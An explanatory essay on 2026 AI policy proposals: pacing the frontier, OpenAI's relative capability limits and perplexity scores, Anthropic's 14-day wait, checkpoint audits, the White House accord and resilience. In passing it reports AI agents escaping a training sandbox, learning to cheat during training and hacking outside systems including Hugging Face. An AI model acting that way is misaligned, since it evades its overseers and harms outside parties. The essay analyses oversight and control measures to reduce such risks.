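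## What could reduce both risks at once?

Access restrictions apply only once a model exists. By then the model may already have misbehaved inside the company that trained it, and keeping everyone else out can make that company more powerful. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed controls at an earlier stage, covering which models companies build, how fast they build them and who monitors the work.

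These limits can also fail or backfire. A waiting period may be too short to make anyone safer, and a regulator with enough power to stop every company may itself have too much. Evaluating a proposal therefore means asking whether it lowers the chance of losing control of AI and whose power it increases.

### Why speed matters for both risks

In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), to give efforts to prevent harm time to keep up with what models can do. Altman and Musk supported the call. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, which stops progress and may restart it in worse conditions. Pacing means going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slowing down when institutions can't cope. Leicht complains that nobody knows what this would involve in practice. He expects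 policymakers to turn to a flawed version if no one works out a better one first.

The greatest worry about speed is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one at a growing pace. People would have less and less time to find a fault in one model before it affected the next one.

Acceleration also makes a lead more valuable. Recall the two companies three months apart, whose capability doubled in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. The leader ended up almost five times as capable as its rival. If a speed limit kept the doubling time at 12 months, three months would always be a quarter of a doubling, and the leader's advantage would stay at:

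**⁴√2 ≈ 1.19, or about 19%**

A limit on acceleration could therefore reduce both risks without anyone having to decide which users are trustworthy. But it has to cover everyone near the frontier. If a law slowed five companies and exempted a secret military project, the project would pull ahead, and the people in charge of it would gain the power the law had kept from the companies.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

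In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

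Altman and Brockman give a reason that goes beyond misalignment. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control". Suppose a government asks such a system to redesign the country's banking rules. The system does as asked and the new rules work, but no human can understand them. If something later went wrong, nobody could tell whether the rules were to blame or change them safely.

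A cap on capability would also limit what an owner or anyone else could do with an obedient AI. Most safety measures lack this benefit. Better alignment, for example, makes a powerful system more useful to whoever it obeys.

The proposal is much weaker on how to enforce such a cap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a sensible criterion but not yet a specific test. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

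That description of the text is fair, though it may be too harsh on the company. OpenAI reports that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that this had "a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that laboratories don't fall behind for being careful. Still, OpenAI decided on that pause by itself and could end it by itself.

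If the largest laboratories set the thresholds together, they would also decide what evidence a newcomer has to produce. A university spin-off might not be able to afford to prove that its safeguards work, while a company with thousands of safety staff could. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but the decision will stay with the laboratories unless someone creates a way for society to make it.

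### Measuring intelligence by perplexity

A limit also needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts text, which it describes as its "closest approximation of model IQ".

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose a text continues with three words to which the model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. To get the perplexity, turn each fraction upside down, multiply the results, and take the cube root because there are three words:

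**perplexity = ∛(2 × 4 × 8) = ∛64 = 4**

On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and one that gave each a probability of 1 would score 1, so lower is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published eight days before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most modern techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict an enormous amount of text. Learning to predict text can produce intelligence because reliably predicting the next line of a computer program, for example, requires working out what the program does.

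Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. METR's researchers analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each model on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the models' training. Log-perplexity, the logarithm of the score, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

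Given these figures, a threshold would be hard to plan around. If regulators set one at 0.1 below the current log-perplexity, developers would have reached it in four and a half years at the old rate, but would reach it in less than eight months at the new one. Amodei opened his June essay by comparing the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

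A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, and a cap on chips would not account for that.

A published number is also harder for an official to manipulate than a judgement about whether a model is "safe", so officials would have less opportunity to punish a company the president dislikes. Published numbers can also help outsiders watch for concentrated power if companies include models they haven't released. METR's chart of OpenAI's data includes one internal model. Outsiders can compare a company's internal model with the best public one to get some idea of how much stronger the company's own tools are.

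But the score describes a base model, before reinforcement learning turns it into an agent. OpenAI's agents learned to cheat during that later training, and a company can also get much better answers from the same model by giving it more computing power. Two systems with identical base models could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A strict limit on perplexity would give developers a strong incentive to focus on the later stages.

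Models from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI can't publish the code it tests on without letting rivals train on it, and models that split text into different tokens produce scores that aren't directly comparable. An independent body could solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret texts and scoring them per character instead of per token. OpenAI wants limits set relative to human ability, so the body would still have to relate the scores to that. This is difficult because a model can predict text better than any person and still be worse than most people at running a shop.

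### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier.

He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt the last point. People have held back from human cloning and the genetic engineering of future children, so it isn't obvious that a pause is infeasible. But those technologies offered much less money and military power than AI does, so they are poor guides to whether governments would hold back on AI.

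The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. As an experiment, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait could grow over time.

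Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is probably the bigger sacrifice of the two steps. The leading companies have been within a few months of one another, so six weeks is a noticeable part of any lead. Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the news.

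The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing. In his reply to the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises Amodei's speed from 50 to 85 and insists that the driver needs to stop. Even if the dangerous stage is six generations of Claude away, which he considers optimistic, six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days.

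Häggström is right that a 14-day wait does little now, when new generations arrive months apart and the previous model can continue the research during the wait. It would matter more if new generations arrived faster. Because each model must wait 14 days before it can help build the next, there could be at most 26 rounds of self-improvement in a year, or four with a 90-day wait.

A wait also helps only if someone uses it to find problems. OpenAI did not understand what its agents' messages meant for more than six weeks, and a 14-day wait would have ended long before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

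The pledge limits Anthropic's power only narrowly. During the 14 days, the company could still use the model to plan its business, write its software or advise its chief executive. It would also have to decide for itself what counts as improving capabilities. For example, work that makes a model better at following instructions is both safety research and a way to build a more capable product.

### A wait that someone else can check

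annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a stricter version. It concerns checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a developer saves during training.

The developer would send an auditor a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each checkpoint, which would start a waiting period of a fixed number of days. During that period, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The law might set the wait at 10 days at first and later raise it to as many as 90, because some problems of stronger models take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together or when one works for weeks. The rule would apply to any family of models that had become substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait.

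Developers could keep training models during the delay. Blocking training would encourage them to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods could accumulate and then produce a sudden jump in capability. In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. A public body would then confirm or cancel the exemption.

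This does more to reduce both risks than Anthropic's pledge does. An auditor can't see everything a company does with its computers, but a filed hash proves that the weights existed by a certain date, so the company couldn't later claim it had waited longer. And because the rule blocks nearly all internal use, a chief executive couldn't spend the waiting period asking the new model for political strategy. But the auditor would gain power, and the public body's review matters because an auditor friendly to one company could grant it exemptions and refuse them to its rivals.

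The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a more drastic idea. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing only AI systems trained at least nine months ago to do or assist AI research.

| Wait before a model may help with AI research | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's pledge) | 26 | 12 weeks |
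| 60 days (Amodei's proposed law, low end) | 6 | About 1 year |
| 90 days (Amodei's proposed law, high end) | 4 | About 1½ years |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 1 | 4½ years |

Nine months is longer than most measured lags between the best closed models and open-weight ones. If those lags held, a leading laboratory's researchers would be working with AI no better than what anyone could download. That would almost remove the advantage that worries people most about internal deployment. The rule would also be very hard to enforce, since every laboratory would be tempted to use the downloadable models, and small developers might ignore the rule altogether.

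Companies could also limit themselves without waiting for a law, an idea that predates the 2026 proposals. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested that each laboratory work out how fast it could safely improve its AI and promise not to go faster. It made an exception for a laboratory that would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Nearly every laboratory thinks its rivals are less cautious, so the exception could make the promise meaningless unless an outsider judged whether it applied.

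### One project, several companies or an international body

A speed limit doesn't settle who should build the most advanced AI. Putting all of it in one national project would end the race inside that country and give the project time for safety work, which would lower the chance of losing control if its leaders used the time well. But there would be no rival system to expose a fault in the project's AI, and a president or director who controlled the project would have exclusive access to the strongest AI, which is what Davidson and colleagues fear most. In their fictional scenario, Nathan Reeves uses such a project to take over the United States.

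Altman has also rejected the idea of one laboratory holding AI and sharing the gains. This is a weak protection because the laboratory could stop sharing. People who depend on its generosity can't strike or take their business elsewhere, and they have no AI of their own to help them resist.

Several allied governments could run an advanced AI project together, so no single leader commanded it. That would be safer for their citizens than a project under one president, provided each government could see what the others were doing with the technology and could refuse to go along. It would do little for people elsewhere, such as in Brazil or India, who would face one bloc with the strongest AI in the world. China would also have an urgent reason to catch up, which could restart the race the project was supposed to end.

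OpenAI prefers competition, which Altman and Brockman say "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition also helps their company, which sells AI, but the argument is sound as long as the competitors stay close. However, as Cotra describes, companies in a close race have less time for safety. Shared rules could ease this problem, because if every company has to wait 60 days, none loses its place by spending those days on tests. This is the best argument for combining competition with a speed limit, but it fails if one important competitor refuses to follow the rules.

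Coordination with China is the obvious candidate for reducing both risks. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while holding firm on export controls for chips. Some fear that China would overtake the United States if American development slowed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

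That lead is not very large, if the three-month lag of the best Chinese open-weight model is a guide. Stronger internal models would lengthen it, and a 90-day wait on research use would delay a company's progress by less than 90 days. But several consecutive waits could use up much of the lead, which helps explain why Amodei also wants tighter chip controls. The Chinese government may see the combination as a request for both countries to slow down while the United States stays ahead.

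Some diplomacy has begun. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. This could make either government less likely to mistake an escaped agent for an attack, without reducing the power of either. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Constantin also lists a July appeal by 1,134 employees of AI companies as a forerunner of OpenAI's proposal. The AI Futures Project quotes an open letter asking governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

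In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's long-range plan, countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home. The project now thinks starting with domestic rules may be better in practice. A country that already inspects its own laboratories can show others how inspection works and has something to offer in a negotiation.

An international body's power would depend on its job. If it built AI itself, it would have all the dangers of a single project, and people who objected would have even fewer places to turn. A body that only inspected datacenters and published its findings would have much less power, but it would need governments to act on those findings, and the strongest countries could refuse. A body that could order a slowdown but had no AI of its own seems a better compromise, though it would still need rules about who could give that order and how a country could contest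 it.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing control | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| One national project | Lower if its leaders use the extra time | The government and the project's leaders |
| One project shared by allies | Lower, unless rivals race to catch up | The allied governments |
| Competing companies without shared rules | Higher, because safety work costs them their place | Whichever company pulls ahead |
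| Competing companies under shared rules | Lower if the rules cover every serious competitor | Whoever writes and enforces the rules |
| International inspectors | Lower if they can detect secret training | States that can block or ignore them |

### The White House accord

The US government chose a lighter arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should receive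 reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

These are good measures against loss of control, partly because they cover training as well as release. The board committee is useful because executives can ignore internal warnings. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives would have found it harder to ignore a committee that had heard directly from the people giving those warnings.

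The committee could also restrain a chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's AI, if auditors looked for such misuse. But a founder who controls most of the votes could replace the directors. Another gap in the accord is that auditors may check that a model doesn't hack by accident without checking who is allowed to make it hack.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsweek commentary objected that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

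Amodei has the better case. A company under commercial pressure can weaken its own audits without breaking any law, and the public may never hear about it. The accord says governments may eventually turn its measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could spread good practices quickly, but they also let six large companies write the standards that later competitors may have to meet.

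### Several overseers instead of one

Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues that the public has been trusting the frontier laboratories, on faith, to make automated AI research go well. Its author nevertheless opposed imposing safety standards for now because he doubted that policymakers could design any of them well. That doubt is a reason to start with rules that produce information, such as reporting duties, because they do less harm than bans when badly designed.

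Amodei's embedded evaluators would be one source of information. They would work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. Because they would see training as it happens, they could notice a strange pattern before it leads to an incident, which an auditor who visits once a year can't. But an ordinary employee doesn't see what the chief executive asks the strongest model to do, so some evaluators would need more access to guard against concentrated power, including records of how senior staff use unreleased models and who receives the company's computing power.

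These evaluators should also be able to publish their findings. If they can only warn the company, they help it avoid accidents but don't help the public check its power. Researchers outside the company need access too, so they can repeat a test that an evaluator got wrong. Training methods, ways to build weapons and similar secrets would have to stay private, but a neutral third party could decide what to withhold, so the company wouldn't control which evidence against it became public.

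Companies and governments could limit their own discretion by publishing, before they test a model, which results would lead them to withhold it. They would also state what evidence would end the restriction and name someone independent to hear appeals. With a clear threshold, Anthropic would have known in June what it had to fix, and its customers would have known why they had lost Fable. But developers may train their models to pass a published test, so testers would need to announce the standard and keep the individual questions secret.

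A law could also give several bodies the power to object. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he wants people to still be able to sue a company that complies if its carelessness causes harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. Fifty states and thousands of judges are harder to capture than one federal office, and a court can hear from a victim whom federal officials would rather ignore. However, a small developer may struggle with several sets of rules, so narrow federal standards on a few technical questions would make sense.

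It is uncertain whether Congress will pass such a law. Parekh notes in a second post that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. But Trump has resisted new AI safety rules.

Mowshowitz is more critical of Amodei's theory of how companies improve one another. In what Amodei calls a "race to the top", a leading company adopts a good practice that attracts employees and customers, and its rivals follow. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice decided it. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing toward both safety and superintelligence, and that the safety standard it aims for is far too low. Legal rules would let a company keep competing on safety without needing to be first to superintelligence.

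### Resilience

Better defences would reduce the need for many restrictions. Anthropic's June policy proposals included measures to make society more resilient, and in *AI #173*, Mowshowitz judged them insufficient but obviously worth doing.

Resilience against misuse can also help prevent loss of control. An agent that escapes its developer needs computers to run on, passwords to steal and software flaws to exploit. If hospitals, universities and cloud companies patch their software quickly and spot strange activity on their networks, the agent will have fewer computers it can use. In early 2026 METR thought that rogue deployments at the leading companies could not yet withstand serious security measures. Stronger security could keep that true for longer, though nobody should expect it to hold against a superintelligence.

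Resilience also tends to spread power. A hospital with well-maintained software doesn't have to ask an AI company for access to the best model for finding flaws. A government that screens orders for synthetic DNA has less reason to decide which biologists may use a chatbot.

Some defences against loss of control make it easier to concentrate power. A government could use the same tools to watch for a rogue agent and to read its citizens' messages. Defences against disease also differ in how much they reveal about people. Tracking everyone's movements reveals a great deal about each person. Testing a city's sewage for new viruses reveals very little, so it is the better choice where both would give enough warning.

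Most of these measures, unlike a limit on superintelligence, need no agreement between rival countries. A country can pay for software repairs, faster updates and vaccine factories even if no other country does, and they remain useful if AI progress is slower than expected. They take years to put in place, so a government that waits until the next model appears will have few options besides another restriction.
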